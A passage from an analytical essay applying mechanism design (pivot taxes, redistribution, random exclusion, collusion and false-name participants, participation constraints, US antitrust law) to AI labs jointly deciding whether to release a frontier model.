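Finding such rules for more participants took a decade. In 2012, Victor Naroditskiy and co-authors proved upper limits on the guarantee and conjectured that rules could reach them. For four participants the limit is 2/3 (about 0.667), and successive rules achieved 0.333, 0.459, 0.600 and 0.625. Guo then trained small neural networks to compute the free term. After each round of training, an exact optimisation program searched for the reports on which the rule did worst, and Guo added these to the training examples. The resulting rules come within 0.0001 of the limit for four participants and for five, where the limit is 5/7.

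The exact search matters because tests on random reports can miss the worst cases. In *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, Wang, Zuo and Guo (2022) trained a rule for ten participants on random reports only. On fresh random reports, it seemed to guarantee 0.896. On difficult cases generated by a second network, the operator would have had to add outside money worth up to six times the group's best possible total.

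These guarantees are weaker than they sound for a release decision, because the ratio counts the unspent project cost as part of what the participants have. Suppose everyone knows that no lab can lose more than 4 or gain more than 16. Adding 4 to every net value turns the five-lab example into a project that costs 20, with reports of 13, 0, 1, 5 and 3. The reports total 22, so under a guarantee of 5/7 the operator can keep up to 6.3. That is only slightly less than the pivot tax of 7, and about three times the release's net value of 2.

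Large groups can do much better. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, proves that the guarantee can approach 1 as the number of participants grows. An earlier proof, from 2019, required values to come in units no smaller than some fixed size. The ideal payment depends on how far the total falls short of the project cost, but the operator cannot use that figure to set a participant's payment, because the total includes the participant's own report. Guo's rule replaces the missing report with one drawn from the other participants and averages over the draws. It then estimates the error in this average the same way, then the error in that correction, and so on. A small surcharge covers any remaining deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo rewrote. The errors shrink so slowly that the guarantee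 is informative only for thousands of participants, and so does not help with five labs.

### Leaving one lab out at random

The operator can keep all the tax money inside the group if it accepts some wrong decisions. In a method Boi Faltings proposed in 2005, the operator picks one lab at random, ignores its report, runs the pivotal mechanism among the others, and pays their taxes to the excluded lab. That lab cannot influence what it receives, and the others face the ordinary pivotal mechanism, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for every lab.

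| Lab left out | Sum of the other reports | Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | hold | none |
| B | +6 | go | A pays B 3 |
| C | +5 | go | A pays C 4 |
| D | +1 | go | A pays D 8 |
| E | +3 | go | A pays E 6 |

The model is released with probability 4/5, so the labs gain 1.6 on average. They would gain 2 with the perfect decision and lose 5 under the pivotal mechanism without refunds. The payments are rather arbitrary, since D receives 8 if the draw leaves it out, even though it wanted the release anyway.

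*Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, by Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues, examines a version without this windfall. The draw still affects the decision, but each lab pays or receives its average amount across the possible draws. A would pay 4.2, of which B would get 0.6, C 0.8, D 1.6 and E 1.2. A would owe this even if the draw left it out and the outcome was hold.

Random exclusion provably secures at least (n − 1)/n of the best total on average, which is 80 percent for five participants. A mixture does slightly better, with n/(n + 1), but it builds the project regardless of the reports with probability 1/(n + 1), so five labs would be agreeing to a one-in-six chance of releasing any model. This measure is lenient, because a rule that builds the project as soon as one participant votes for it guarantees 1/n, the same as the pivotal mechanism. Such a rule lets any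 single actor go ahead, which is what produces the unilateralist's curse.

The 80 percent guarantee also assumes that no outcome has a negative value for anyone, which is not true of a dangerous release. If B stood to lose 100 instead of 4, the total would be −94 and the model should be held. But the operator would still leave B out one time in five, and the other reports would then sum to +6. The model would be released, B would receive 3, and the average loss to the group would be 18.8. With B's loss back at 4, if A gained only 6, the total would be −1, and random exclusion would still release the model with a probability of 2/5.

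Random exclusion works well when the stakes are ordinary. Hashimoto and Shiozawa simulated groups of three to ten participants whose net values were equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. On average, random exclusion left participants better off than the pivotal mechanism, majority voting, a unanimity rule or a randomly chosen dictator, though majority voting also performed well. They also prove that the expected loss from random exclusion shrinks to zero as the same group is copied more and more times. Labs could sensibly use the method for a dispute about launch dates or shared standards. If one lab believes a release could ruin it, the group would need some protection against leaving out that lab's report.

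### Reporting in turn

A's tax of 7 is high only because of what the others report, and they can lower it without changing the decision. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, use this in a procedure where participants announce their values one after another. A participant announces the highest value allowed if their true value and the values already announced together cover the project's cost, so that fewer of the others are pivotal.

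Apt and Estévez-Fernández give an example with three participants and a project that costs 300, or 100 each. Two supporters value it at 110 each, and an opponent values it at 80. If all three report honestly at the same time, the project goes ahead and the supporters pay a tax of 10 each. If one supporter speaks last and announces 300, the other pays nothing. If the opponent speaks last and announces 300, nobody pays. They prove that some order always removes every tax, provided the last speaker would not have been pivotal.

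In a version of the five-lab example where E reports last, the other labs' reports sum to +3, so E's honest report of −1 would not stop the release. If E reports +6 instead, the reports other than A's sum to zero and A owes no tax. E's payoff is −1 with either report, but when E reports +6, the labs together keep the whole gain of 2.

This depends entirely on E's goodwill. E could instead announce −2.9, which costs E nothing but raises A's tax to 8.9 and makes D pay 0.9. E might well prefer that if it is a rival. The operator also cannot choose a suitable order in advance without knowing who will be pivotal. If A speaks last, it pays the full 7.

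Goodwill causes a further problem because it removes the tax that kept A honest. Suppose A gains only 6, so that the total is −1 and the model should be held. A speaks first and announces 8. When E's turn comes, the others' announcements sum to +2, so E would have to pay a tax of 2 to stop the release and avoid a loss of 1. E therefore accepts the release and announces +6 to spare A the tax. A gets a release worth 6 without paying any tax, and the group loses 1. Apt and Estévez-Fernández acknowledge that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy in their procedure, and they obtain an equilibrium only by ruling out such deviations.

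### The expected-externality mechanism

The remaining option is to require only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest. This weaker standard, from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, allows both the right decision and a balanced budget. They set out the payments in a 1979 article, and Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year. Each lab pays for the harm its report would cause the others on average, given what everyone believes about their values, rather than for the harm it actually causes, as under the pivotal mechanism. This average does not depend on what the others report, so the operator can pass each lab's payment to them without affecting what they should report.

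Suppose a developer gains either 6 or 2 from a release, and a rival loses either 4 or 1. All four combinations are equally likely, and both labs know this. The model should be released unless the gain is 2 and the loss is 4. With the following payments from the developer to the rival, each lab does best on average by reporting honestly.

| | Rival reports a loss of 1 | Rival reports a loss of 4 |
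|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a gain of 6 | go, pays 3 | go, pays 2 |
| Developer reports a gain of 2 | go, pays 1 | hold, pays 0 |

All the money stays between the two labs. In either column, the developer pays 2 more if it reports a gain of 6 instead of 2. That report changes the outcome only if the rival loses 4, which happens half the time, so the average harm to the rival is 2. In either row, the rival earns 1 more if it reports a loss of 1 instead of 4, because half the time that report secures the developer a gain of 2. A developer that gains 6 expects a payoff of 3.5 if it is honest and 2.5 if it reports 2.

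But if the developer learns that the rival will lose only 1, it does better to report a gain of 2, because it then gets the same release and pays 1 instead of 3. The developer can expect to gain from this lie whenever it thinks the smaller loss is more than two-thirds likely, so a leaked sales forecast could be enough. Under the pivotal mechanism, the same leak would not make lying profitable.

The operator also needs to know the odds to set the payments, and both labs must accept those odds. Companies that sell similar products every year might agree on them. A new kind of model has no track record, and the labs would have reason to argue over the odds before reporting anything, because the odds determine who pays whom. The rival may also prefer to stay out. If a release loses it 4 and gains the developer 6, the rival receives 2 and is still 2 worse off than under a hold.

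## Collusion and fake participants

The pivot tax stops B from exaggerating on its own, because forcing a hold would cost it 6 and save it only 4. If C exaggerates too, both can avoid the tax. Suppose B and C each report −20. The sum falls to −31 and the outcome is hold. Removing either lab's report leaves a sum of −11, which still gives a hold, so neither lab is pivotal and neither pays. B avoids a loss of 4 and C avoids a loss of 3.

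Supporters of the release can do something similar. If D reports +9 instead of +1, the reports other than A's sum to +1, so the decision would be "go" even without A, and A no longer pays its tax of 7. D pays nothing either. A can also avoid the tax without a partner by setting up a subsidiary, registering it as a sixth lab and having it report +8.

| | False reports | Sum | Outcome | Taxes | Gain to the schemers |
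|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | none | +2 | go | A pays 7 | |
| B and C collude | B −20, C −20 | −31 | hold | none | B 4, C 3 |
| D helps A | D +9 | +10 | go | none | A 7 |
| A adds a subsidiary | subsidiary +8 | +10 | go | none | A 7 |
| B adds a subsidiary | B −20, subsidiary −20 | −34 | hold | none | B 4 |

D's favour lets the labs keep the whole gain of 2, and only the recipient of the tax loses. The same trick also works when the release is a mistake. If A gained only 6, the true total would be −1, yet A and D could each report +9 and get the release without paying tax. If they each reported +100, they could release a model that harmed the other three labs by any total below 100. A public term would stop them only if it was about as large as their exaggerations.

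### What the pivot tax leaves out

Each tax measures the difference that one lab makes by itself. A, D and E would together gain 9 from the release, which B and C together block. But given C's report of −20, B's report changes nothing, and given B's report, C's changes nothing either, so neither lab pays for any part of the 9. If B and C were a single company, it would lose a net 7 from the release but have to pay 9 to block it, so it would report honestly and accept the release.

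Green and Laffont (1979) point out in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that an operator that knows which labs act together can treat each group as one participant. But if any group might form, no mechanism that always picks the best outcome can make honesty the best strategy for every group. Bennett and Conn (1977) proved this independently in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*.

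A short argument shows the conflict for B and C. Let T be the sum of the other three reports, and let x be 1 for go and 0 for hold. Individual honesty requires Groves payments, so the pair together pay

h_B(r_C) + h_C(r_B) − (2T + r_B + r_C)x,

where h_B and h_C are the free terms. To keep the pair honest as a single participant, this amount must equal k − Tx, where k does not depend on what B and C report. Under hold, that means h_B(r_C) + h_C(r_B) = k. A low enough report from C produces a hold whatever B reports, so h_C must be the same for every r_B. By the same reasoning, h_B must be the same for every r_C. But under go the two free terms must add up to k + T + r_B + r_C, which changes with the reports. No free terms can satisfy both conditions.

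Green and Laffont prove that, for any group size above one, no mechanism that is truthful for individuals and always picks the best outcome can resist collusion by every group of that size. So even a designer who accepts that pairs will cheat can't stop all groups of three.

Some colluding groups change the decision, as B and C do, and others only cut the payments, as A and D do. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, found that earlier work had concentrated on collusion to cut payments. They illustrate collusion that changes the decision with ten people and a project that costs 4 per person. Three people value it at 10 and seven at 3, so the project goes ahead because its total value of 51 exceeds its total cost of 40. Everyone pays 4, and the seven lose 1 each. If all seven report zero, there is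 no project and nobody pays, so the mechanism depends on honest reports from the people whom the resulting decision will hurt.

### When a deal holds and when it breaks

Price-fixing cartels tend to break down because each member can gain by undercutting the others, but neither B nor C gains by breaking their deal. If B expects C to report −20, the release is held and B pays nothing whether it reports −20 or its true −4. The same is true for C, and D loses nothing by helping A.

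Green and Laffont show that a group's best joint lie is for every member to submit the same report. The members are then either all pivotal or all not pivotal, so identical members don't need to pay each other. In a large population, each member of a group of n should report about n times the group's average true value. Under this rule, B and C would each report −7. They would still get the hold, and each would pay a tax of 2, leaving B better off by 2 and C by 1.

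Reporting −20 avoids even that tax but is riskier. If A hears of the plan and reports +30, the outcome is still hold, so A pays nothing, but B and C owe 10 each. D also takes a risk when it helps A. If B's report were −8 instead of −4, D's +9 would force the release, and D would owe 3 for an outcome it values at 1.

The partners can also hurt each other. If B quietly reports −4 while C reports −20, B gets its hold for free, but C becomes pivotal and owes 5 to avoid a loss of 3. A lab could make a rival lose money this way by proposing a deal and then reporting honestly.

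Some deals need enforcement because a member loses money by lying. Suppose C and E don't want to lie and ask B alone to report −10. B would owe 6 to avoid a loss of 4, so it would end up 2 worse off, while C and E would save 4 between them. They could offer B a payment of 3. If they pay in advance, B does better to keep the money and report honestly, and if they promise to pay afterwards, they do better not to pay. Strangers probably wouldn't trust each other to keep the deal, but companies that expect to make many more decisions together might.

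Green and Laffont prove that when participants' values are random draws and each participant is uncertain about everyone else's, the chance that any small group can gain by lying approaches zero as the population grows. In their concluding version, "small" means fewer members than the sixth root of the population, which is ten for a population of a million. Larger groups would struggle to police their own members. The sixth root of five is about 1.3, so with five labs the result does not apply to even a pair.

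### One lab under several names

A fake participant removes the problem of trust, because A can rely on its own subsidiary. A can also lower its payment without exaggerating, by splitting its honest +9 into two reports of +4.5. The total is still +2, but each name is pivotal and pays 2.5, so A pays 5 instead of 7. With three names it pays 3, with four it pays 1, and with five it pays nothing. An auditor who compared the combined reports with A's accounts would find them accurate.

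*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows the same weakness in VCG auctions on the internet, where a bidder needs only another email address to create a new identity. In its example, one bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for a single item. If the first bidder uses one name, it wins both items and pays 12. If it instead bids 7 for one item under each of two names, it still wins both but pays 5 for each, or 10 in total. The paper also proves that no auction of this kind can always reach the best allocation and leave bidders with no reason to use extra names.

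They also show that VCG is safe if an additional bidder adds less to the total surplus when more bidders are already present. The five-lab example violates this condition. When one half of A joins the four other labs, the best outcome is still hold and the surplus stays at zero. Adding the second half then raises the surplus to 2. Supporters of a project reinforce each other in this way whenever none of them could get it approved alone, and so do opponents when none of them could block it alone.

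A rule can resist collusion among real participants and still fail against fake names, although Yokoo and colleagues call false names a restricted form of collusion. Suppose a seller sets a fixed price and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group gains by misreporting its members' values, but any buyer can improve its odds by entering again under a fake name.

Dropping the payments does not solve the problem of fake participants either. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies votes between two alternatives. Under majority rule, a person can gain by voting twice. If extra identities are free, the best rule that removes this incentive and treats both alternatives alike picks an alternative outright only when the vote is unanimous. Otherwise it tosses a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

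Voting rules can do better if each extra identity has a cost. Let c be that cost as a fraction of what a voter gains from winning. The best rule then picks the leading alternative with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1, as long as both sides have at least one vote. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so its expected benefit never exceeds its cost. With c at 0.15, a vote of 3 to 2 gives the larger side a 65 percent chance. If allies can share the cost of fake votes, the rule has to favor the leader less, and the chance falls to 57.5 percent. In very large electorates, the first rule almost always picks the majority's choice, but with c at 0.1 and support between one third and two thirds, the second picks the minority's choice at least 40 percent of the time.

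Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, note that the rule works only if the designer sets c by the lowest cost any voter might face. Registering a company costs so little that c is near zero when billions are at stake. Majority rule becomes safe against a single cheat once c reaches one half, so for A, with a stake of $9 billion, a second identity would have to cost at least $4.5 billion. Admitting only companies that have trained a frontier model themselves might bring the cost close to that amount.

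### Collusion in the laboratory

In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2013) tested how readily people find ways to collude. Groups in a laboratory used the pivotal mechanism to decide on various alternatives, some of which set two subgroups against each other. All participants knew everyone's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude that required every member to do the same thing. Members of a subgroup could talk to each other in only one of the two treatments.

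Participants colluded when they could talk to each other, but colluded little without communication, even though they had all the information they needed. In an earlier version of the study, Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) also report that subgroups that could not communicate did not learn to collude with experience, whereas collusion among those that could became more pronounced over time. The researchers explain much of this behaviour with a model in which people make mistakes and have beliefs about whether others of their own type make similar ones.

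This supports Green and Laffont's view that tacit groups have difficulty forming because each member has to guess how many others will join. That is reassuring for a town voting on streetlights, but the treatment with communication is the relevant one for labs. Labs would also be better placed to collude than the participants were, because they would have more money at stake and professional advisers. They would know less about each other's values, but B and C do not need precise figures. If the other labs are honest, any pair of reports at or below −9 holds the release without B or C paying anything.

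### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough defence is to stop measuring how much each participant cares. Bierbrauer and Hellwig find that voting is the only mechanism that treats participants alike, keeps individuals honest and resists collusion by groups, whatever the participants believe about each other. The decision can depend only on how many participants favour the project, and their payments only on the decision. Any threshold for approval is allowed. The result assumes that members of a colluding group do not pay each other. If they can, and a majority decides, A could buy E's vote for slightly more than 1.

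In theory, a designer who knows how likely each combination of participants' values is can do better. When those values are correlated, the side bets of Crémer and McLean induce honest reports, but two participants can defeat the bets by coordinating their reports. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) derives the best scheme that withstands such coordination. In some cases, the scheme departs from the efficient decision to make collusion less attractive.

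Laffont and Martimort (1998), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the loss from preventing collusion varies with the correlation between participants' values. In its model, a third party offers two participants a side contract but cannot see their true values, so the colluders also need reasons to be honest with each other. If the two values almost always match, the government can refuse to provide the good whenever the reports differ. This breaks up the coalition with little loss, because honest reports rarely differ. When the correlation is weaker, distortions are harder to avoid. Like the side bets, the scheme works only if the designer knows how likely each combination of values is. With five labs, smaller groups could also form inside larger ones, which cannot happen in the paper's two-participant model.

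*Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* (Safronov, 2018) keeps the efficient decision by changing who compensates whom. Under Clarke's rule, a lab pays for its effect on all the others combined. In Safronov's mechanism, each pair of participants settles separately for their effects on each other. An honest participant is then guaranteed its expected payoff under efficient decisions, whatever the others report. A group that lies cannot take anything from honest outsiders, so it becomes a "residual claimant", in the words of a University of Nottingham summary. Suppose efficient decisions are worth 5 to the labs on average, and honesty guarantees A, D and E a combined 3. B and C share the remaining 2, so if they lie and the decisions get worse, the loss comes out of their share.

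The proof requires independent private values, so it doesn't cover the labs' estimates of danger. The operator must also know the probabilities to compute the averages, as in the expected-externality mechanism.

Knowing which labs might work together would help the designer. Guo and Yannelis (2022), in *Robust coalitional implementation*, find that the possible decision rules are strictly limited without this knowledge, and that information about the likely groups relaxes the limits. Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proposed in 2012 to ask the participants themselves. In their auction for a single good, each bidder does best to reveal both its value and its partners, because the auctioneer can reward a declared group by ignoring its members' bids against each other when setting the price. In a release decision, the same treatment would raise the price. B and C pay nothing for a hold if they collude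 in secret, but would face a price of 9 if they declared themselves a group.

Limits on reports are easier to apply. Suppose no lab may report a loss above 5. B and C can still force a hold by reporting −5 each, but each would owe 4, so B would gain nothing and C would lose 1. But if E also reports −5, nobody is pivotal and the hold again costs them nothing. The limit also prevents labs from reporting larger real losses in full. If B truly stood to lose 12, the right decision would be hold, but the capped reports would sum to +1 and A would release the model. Separate limits for each lab, based on audited sales, would fit better, but they would do little to check the part of a report that reflects danger, which accounts don't record.

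Ownership checks work for plain subsidiaries, because the operator can merge their reports with the parent's. Minority stakes are harder to handle. If D owned a tenth of A, D would honestly report a gain of about 1.9 instead of 1, and the operator would count the extra 0.9 twice, since A's report already includes it. Merging the two labs' reports would also be wrong, because most of D's interests are its own. Ownership checks would miss a new customer or supplier that A persuades to join if it has no ownership link with A.

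Sealed, simultaneous reports prevent labs from adjusting their lies to what others have already reported, but they don't prevent labs from agreeing beforehand on what to report. B and C don't need to see each other's reports to trust their agreement, because neither gains by breaking it. If B did break it, C would be able to tell from the tax it was charged.

Green and Laffont suggested in the 1970s that asking only a random sample of participants would make collusion costly. Leaving out one of five labs at random is a similar method, but it backfires if the omitted lab receives the taxes. When the draw leaves out B, C becomes pivotal and owes 9, which goes to B. If B and C are partners, they could share the money afterwards.

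### Signs a monitor could look for

Green and Laffont expected large colluding groups to be detected, because a group's best lie is a gross exaggeration. They also thought a society could easily infiltrate such groups. The most obvious sign of collusion would be extreme reports on one side with no taxes paid. For example, when B and C lie, the labs report losses of 41 against gains of 10, and the operator collects nothing.

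The operator can refine this by leaving out labs two at a time. Without B and C, the remaining reports sum to +9 and the outcome changes, although neither lab was pivotal alone. A result like this is a reason for an audit but does not prove collusion. If D really gained 9 from the release, the honest reports would be the same as when D lies to help A, and the two-lab test would pick out A and D either way.

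The monitor therefore needs evidence from outside the procedure. It could compare each report with the lab's sales, contracts and earlier reports, and ask why a lab that usually has a stake of 1 now claims 9. Identical figures from different labs would deserve attention because the best joint lie is symmetric. Careful colluders would vary their figures, though. A payment can also be cheap computing power or a generous licence some months later. Over several decisions, the monitor could check whether D's support for A's releases tends to precede A's support for D's.

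Rewards for informers would have to be large. If B confesses before the decision and the operator restores the true reports, A releases the model and B loses 4, so B would want a reward of more than 4.

A handful of frontier labs would be hard to police even with all these checks. A lab needs only one partner to remove a tax, and each lab roughly knows the others' positions. Antitrust law restricts some of what they may discuss, but they have legitimate reasons to meet about safety, and the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly. The labs will probably face repeated release decisions, so they can return favours and punish betrayal. Large reported values are also easier to justify here than in most public projects. B could defend a report of −20 as a 10 percent chance of losing a company worth $200 billion, and a monitor would have little basis for calling that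 estimate dishonest.

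## Getting labs to join, and whether the law lets them

A VCG mechanism determines what the group should do, but it gives nobody the power to make A comply. In the five-lab example, A keeps 2 if it joins, releases the model and pays its tax of 7, but it keeps 9 if it releases the model without joining. B and C also have reason to refuse, because they lose 4 and 3 if the decision is go and receive no compensation.

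A mechanism meets its participation constraints if no participant would do better by staying out. Whether it does depends on the fallback, which is what happens if a participant refuses.

### What each lab gets by refusing

The table compares each lab's payoff inside the procedure with its payoff under four fallbacks. In the fourth column, a regulator allows the release half the time. In the last column, the other four labs decide without the lab that refused, and their choice binds it.

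| Lab | Joins | A releases freely | Hold by default | Regulator decides | The other four decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +9 | 0 | +4.5 | 0 |
| B | −4 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| D | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If A can release freely, it refuses to join. If the fallback is a hold, A and D join, but B, C and E refuse. If the fallback is a regulator that allows the release with probability q, A gets an average of 9q from it, so A joins if q is below 2/9, or about 22 percent. But B, C and E prefer the regulator unless it is certain to allow the release, so no value of q makes all five join.

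Only the last fallback, in which the other labs decide without the one that refuses, gives no lab a reason to refuse, whatever the labs' values are. A lab that joins can always report zero, which leaves the others' choice in place and pays nothing, so joining is never worse than staying out. The right to abstain matters little for B, but if A abstains, the other four can stop the release. Their power to do that has to come from outside the mechanism, such as from a law or a contract that A has already signed.

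A government with such a power could also use it more simply. If it charged A 7 for any release, A would release a model worth 9 to it and hold back one worth 6, and both decisions would be right. The mechanism is useful because the government does not know the figure of 7 and can use the mechanism to find it.

American developers can no longer count on releasing models without government intervention. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A developer that expects more interventions has more reason to accept a procedure that at least lets it pay for a release.

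### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Labs might agree more easily before they know who will build the next model. Suppose five similar labs rotate through the five positions over five releases, so that each lab is the developer once, in B's position once, and so on. If every release has the values in the example, free release gives each lab a total of +2. The mechanism gives each lab −5, because it leads to the same decisions as free release but the lab pays 7 in its turn as developer.

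The mechanism helps only by stopping bad releases. If a release were worth only 1 to the developer, the total would be −6. Under free release, each lab would lose 6 over the five turns, while the mechanism would choose hold and charge nobody. With a mix of good and bad releases, the labs would prefer the mechanism only if more than 7/13 of the releases, about 54 percent, were bad. If the taxes could be returned to the labs without distorting their reports, they would prefer the mechanism if any releases were bad. The difficulty of returning the taxes therefore makes it harder to get labs to sign.

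Real labs do not take turns being in A's position. A lab that expects to be ahead most of the time will often be in that position, and it would want better terms than the others.

### Waiting for others to sign

Even if every lab wants an agreement, each may prefer to leave it to the others. In *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, Sandeep Baliga and Eric Maskin (2003) argue that an efficient outcome on pollution requires somebody to compel participation, because a community that refuses to help pay for cleaner air still breathes it.

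The same arithmetic applies to a shared fund for defending computer networks against AI attacks. Suppose that spending r billion dollars gives each of five labs a benefit worth √r billion dollars. The five do best together by spending $6.25 billion, so each pays $1.25 billion for a benefit of $2.5 billion and gains $1.25 billion. If one lab leaves, the other four do best by spending $4 billion, and the lab that left gains $2 billion without paying. Another lab then has the same reason to leave. The group stops shrinking at two members, who together spend only $1 billion. This happens without any lab lying, and it would happen even if every lab knew the others' values.

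Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato (1999), in *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-Excludable Public Good*, put this choice into the mechanism. Earlier designers had solved free riding within the mechanism by assuming that everyone took part. In Saijo and Yamato's version, everyone first decides whether to join. Those who join then use the mechanism to decide how much of the good to provide, and those who stay out enjoy it for free. Under fairly mild conditions, no mechanism can give everyone a reason to join in every case, and full participation becomes rarer as the group grows.

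When several labs have dangerous models ready, a hold resembles the fund. The delay gives everybody time to repair vulnerable software, but only the labs that hold back lose sales. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk think tank, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

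Anthropic has made its own offer conditional. Felstead quotes an essay in which the company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The prospectus for its share sale appears to set a similar condition. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get its AI to improve itself.

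In theory, a conditional offer can solve the problem of the fund. If the agreement takes effect only when all five labs sign, each lab gains 1.25 by signing and gets no agreement by refusing, so each signs. But if one lab refuses, the other four would still gain 1 each by going ahead without it, which is more than they would get by giving up. The lab that refused can therefore expect them to drop the condition. The condition works better when members would be worse off with a partial agreement than with none. That may be true of a pause, since the labs that stopped would fall behind the one that did not.

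### When every lab has a veto

Suppose instead that the fallback is a hold and that any lab can insist on it. The group then needs B, C and E to consent to the release, so it has to pay them.

With full information, getting every lab to join would be easy, because A and D together gain 10 and the others together lose 8, which leaves enough to compensate everyone. Getting them to join becomes expensive when only the labs know their own losses. Any lab might have a loss large enough to make hold the right decision, and it must not owe anything in that case, so its free term hᵢ can't be positive. Its payoff under a Groves mechanism is the group's total minus hᵢ, so each lab must end up with at least the whole gain of 2. The five labs therefore need at least 10 in total, but the release yields only 2, so somebody outside the group has to add at least 8. With n labs, the shortfall is at least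 n − 1 times the gain.

Accepting some wrong decisions reduces the shortfall, but this may not be enough in large groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider groups in which every member must expect to gain from taking part and the members' payments must cover the project's cost. They require only that honest reporting be each member's best choice on average. As the group and the project's cost grow together, the probability that the group carries out even a clearly worthwhile project can fall to zero.

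For example, suppose a release harms many companies, each of which loses either 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the developer gains 2.5 for every company harmed. The release is worthwhile because the average loss is 2. But one company among thousands hardly affects the decision, so a company that would lose 1 can claim 3 at almost no risk. The developer would then have to pay every company 3, which is more than the 2.5 it gains for each, so the release almost never happens.

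Five labs are far from that limit, since each has a real chance of changing the outcome. The result matters more for proposals to give a veto to everyone a release might harm. It is a reason to represent outsiders by a public term instead of asking each one to consent.

### Labs that stay outside

The planned standards body would start with three American companies, and any private agreement among them would leave out Chinese labs and many developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These outsiders can affect the decision without sending a report. Suppose there is an even chance that an outsider releases an equally capable model during a hold, and that A's release would then do B, C and E no further harm. Their losses from go fall by half, to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. If the gains of A and D stay the same, A's tax drops from 7 to 3. A model worth only 6 to A, which the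 group would have held back before, now has a total of +3, so the group would release it.

Those reports are honest and the decision is right for the members, because a hold now prevents less harm. But members might overstate the chance that an outsider will catch up. That chance is hard to check, and supporters of release have an incentive to believe it is high. The operator could have one independent forecaster estimate it for all members.

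Releasing open weights causes a further problem because it is irreversible. If new evidence appears, a group can withdraw a model that runs only on A's computers. Once people have copied the weights, the group can no longer choose hold, so the comparison should also include the value of waiting for more evidence.

A hold may also slow outsiders down. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", although critics call distillation a standard part of AI development. Outsiders that learn from a rival's released models would lose material during A's hold. How much they depend on that material would determine whether a hold by members alone gains months or only weeks.

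Felstead cites Anthropic's view that a pause would be meaningful only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each verified that the others had stopped. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. For a single model, the conditions can be weaker, but only while A is ahead, because A's decision then matters even if others continue.

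### Penalties for members and for outsiders

The agreement also has to enforce a hold that a member dislikes. If release is worth 6 to A and the group chooses hold, the fine has to exceed 6 to stop A from releasing anyway. A quiet sale to a few customers is harder to detect than a public launch. If inspectors catch half of such sales, the fine has to exceed 12.

Raising the fine much further makes joining less attractive. Inspectors make mistakes, and if they wrongly accuse an honest member 5 percent of the time, a fine of 100 costs that member 5 on average. This is more than the 2 that A gains from the procedure even when the fallback is a hold. A lab also does not know what its next model will be worth, so it may be willing to sign if getting out in an emergency costs 10, but not if it costs 100. Raising the penalty to prevent cheating may therefore leave only two labs in the group.

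Penalties on outsiders give labs a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that have not joined. The equivalent for AI would be for chip makers and cloud companies to refuse service to developers outside the agreement. In the example, A would join if exclusion made it worse off by more than 7. But competitors who organise such a refusal together risk a charge of group boycott under antitrust law, which also makes the legality of the agreement itself doubtful.

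### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the justification.

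Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the labs are rivals agreeing to hold products back. He ranks versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme by how much the labs commit themselves. A lab that pauses on its own under public pressure faces little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal agreement to pause risks per se treatment. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are more defensible, but a failed test at one company still suppresses another's output. The features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notices, verification and penalties, would also prove an illegal agreement.

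Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that an industry could not ask a judge to reconsider.

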